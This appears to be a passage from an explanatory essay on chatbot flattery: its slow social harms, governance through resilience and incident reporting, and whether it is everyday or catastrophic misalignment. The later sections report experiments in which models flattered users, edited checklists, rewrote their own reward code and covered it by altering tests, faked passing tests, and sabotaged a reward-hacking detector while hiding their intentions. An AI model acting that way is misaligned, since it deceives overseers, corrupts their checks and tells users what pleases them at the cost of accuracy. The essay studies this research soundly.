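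Harms that develop slowly are even harder to detect. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people less willing to repair a relationship after a quarrel. If millions of people became slightly worse at ending quarrels over several years, neither a safety test before release nor a two-week A/B test would reveal it. A company could find out by keeping some users on a less agreeable version for a year and comparing their friendships with those of other users, but by then it would have replaced both versions.

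Researchers have had similar trouble with social media. The Times used chat records to count Bowen Wan's doubts, whereas nobody can reconstruct what a teenager felt while scrolling through a feed. But researchers can't tell from a transcript what would have happened without the chatbot.

This problem is serious for the worst outcomes, such as suicide. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were typical and the chatbot had no effect on them, more than 100,000 would still die that way every year, and many would have discussed their despair with it. Tragic transcripts would therefore exist even if ChatGPT were harmless. If it raised the rate by 1 percent, it would cause about 1,000 deaths a year, but the increase would be almost impossible to see in national statistics. It could also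 lower the rate by as much, by getting people to call a crisis line, and the decrease would be equally hard to see.

### Resilience and defenses outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor never assumed that governments would keep up. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute refers to the "pacing problem", in which traditional governance can't match the speed of technological development. This happens with normal technologies too, so slow legislation doesn't refute their thesis that AI is one, but it does weaken the inference that slow diffusion will leave enough time to respond.

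Narayanan and Kapoor draw on Marchant and Stevens, who distinguish four ways to govern a new technology. Governments can analyze the risks in advance, take precautions against them, make companies liable afterwards, or build up society's ability to cope with damage. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the first two poorly suited to AI because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. They think liability works better but warn that it can discourage useful products and that courts may struggle to establish what caused an injury. The dispute over Adam Raine's death is an example of the second problem.

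The remaining option is resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and better public understanding of AI. In their original essay, they presented resilience mainly as an approach to possible catastrophes. They later wrote that they should have been clearer about its role in dealing with diffuse risks, and the gradual effects of flattery seem to be such a risk.

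They also say that governments can and must regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. OpenAI's rollback worked somewhat like a circuit breaker. Everyone could see the crash in share prices, but no public measure shows when a chatbot starts to flatter people. Somebody would have to create one, perhaps by putting the same personal questions to every new version and publishing the results.

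Incident reports are the most promising of their proposals for consumer chatbots. Doctors report suspected side effects of drugs without having to prove the cause, and regulators look for patterns that no single doctor could notice. SB 243's annual reports are a small step toward this, but they cover only suicide and self-harm. People also have to suspect that something went wrong before they can report it, so incident reports would miss harm to satisfied users of flattering chatbots.

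The original essay's other reply is that the main defenses against a misbehaving AI system lie "downstream" of it, outside the model. Banks have financial controls, and critical infrastructure can have better computer security. A person with a medical question also has downstream defenses, such as her doctor, her pharmacist and her friends, but they work only if she talks to them. If the allegations in the Wan case are true, the chatbot weakened the defense that might have caught its mistake. Flattery can weaken these defenses less directly, because someone who feels sure she is right has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

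These replies describe measures that governments and companies have only begun to carry out, so they don't show that correction currently keeps pace. Companies have made the fastest corrections so far, to faults that users noticed and complained about. Harms that develop more slowly have prompted inquiries, lawsuits and disclosure rules, none of which has yet been shown to reduce optimization pressure on a chatbot.

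### Everyday and catastrophic misalignment

How much this delay matters depends on how bad the harm can become. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and better measurements removed the doubt. Everyday misalignment isn't speculative in this sense, because OpenAI has already released a chatbot that flattered people against the company's guidelines, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

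Approval-seeking may well remain a matter of consumer protection. A flattering chatbot isn't pursuing power, and nearly all the harm it does depends on somebody acting on what it says. Most bad plans run into objections from a bank or a spouse, or into practical obstacles. Flattery also doesn't unite users behind a common cause, since a supporter and an opponent of immigration can both be told that they understand the issue unusually well. Governments already have tools for products that please people but hurt some of them, including warnings, age limits and damages.

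Harms that fall under consumer protection can still be serious, as those from cigarettes are. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that if AI is a normal technology, systemic problems such as the erosion of social trust and the pollution of information are far more important than catastrophic scenarios. They consider these problems extremely serious, though unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

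Approval-seeking could become worse than a consumer problem if it affects what people believe. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreement hardened people's existing opinions. Nobody knows whether this effect lasts or extends to politics, but people might find it harder to compromise if everyone had a private adviser who took their side. A trusted chatbot would also be useful to anyone who later wanted to steer its users, including its owner or a government. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but flattery is a different danger because it tells people what they already want to hear.

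Dependence is more of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own case for safety. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, which requires people who can tell when a system is wrong. People who are used to an assistant that praises their judgment may become worse at this. An auditor who asks an agreeable assistant whether she has checked enough is likely to be told that she has. This argument relies on professionals behaving like the participants in experiments about personal quarrels, which is uncertain because auditors have colleagues, written procedures and a reputation to lose.

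### Whether flattery could lead to other misconduct

A third possibility is that a model rewarded for pleasing people learns more generally to do whatever earns a high score. Experiments on this question mostly study reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Flattery that wins a thumbs-up is arguably a mild form of reward hacking.

In an early test, Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks in which cheating became steadily more serious (*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues, 2024). At first the model could earn rewards by agreeing with a user's politics. Later it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Finally, the researchers gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which they had never trained it to change. The model changed the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in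 730, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A model without the earlier training never changed the code in 100,000 trials.

When the researchers retrained the model not to cheat on the early tasks, it tampered with its reward less often but didn't stop completely. However, the series of tasks was artificial and led the model through several stages of worsening behavior, so the result is not evidence that a chatbot trained only on users' ratings would tamper with anything.

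Anthropic's later work used more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a model that had only learned to predict text. They gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming exercises, then trained it on exercises that Anthropic had used to train real models and knew could be cheated on. One trick was to make a program quit before the tests could fail, so that it appeared to pass.

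The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave worse in situations unrelated to the exercises. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and sometimes hid its intentions while pretending to follow the rules. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. The resulting detectors were 65 percent as effective as those written with a normal model.

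Ordinary safety training, based on chat-like requests, made the model behave well in conversations, but the misconduct persisted when it carried out tasks on a computer. A company that tested only conversations could have concluded that it had solved the problem. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it cheated just as much, but the broader misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. The spread from cheating to broader misconduct therefore seems to depend on whether the model learns to treat cheating as breaking the rules.

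It is hard to say which side of that line flattery falls on. ChatGPT was not supposed to flatter people under OpenAI's guidelines, but its training partly rewarded answers they liked, which somewhat resembles the cheating experiment. But a faked test result is plainly a cheat, while a warm answer to a nervous writer may be what the guidelines call for. Rewards for approval are also usually mixed with rewards for accuracy, which discourage flattery. And the researchers had deliberately taught their model how to cheat and picked exercises that made it easy.

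A more direct experiment would be to train copies of one model, giving real users' approval a different weight in each copy's training, and then check each copy for sabotage and deception in computer tasks. Meta's three versions would suit this well. If the copies trained hardest on approval showed no more sabotage or deception than the others, the case for treating flattery as an everyday problem would be much stronger.

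If a model learned something worse than flattery, the damage would still depend on what the model could do. A chatbot that only talks can't delete files, but companies increasingly use the same models to run agents such as OpenAI's dots. Restricting a model's access does little against flattery, but an agent that can't move money or change its own tests can do less harm, whatever it has learned.
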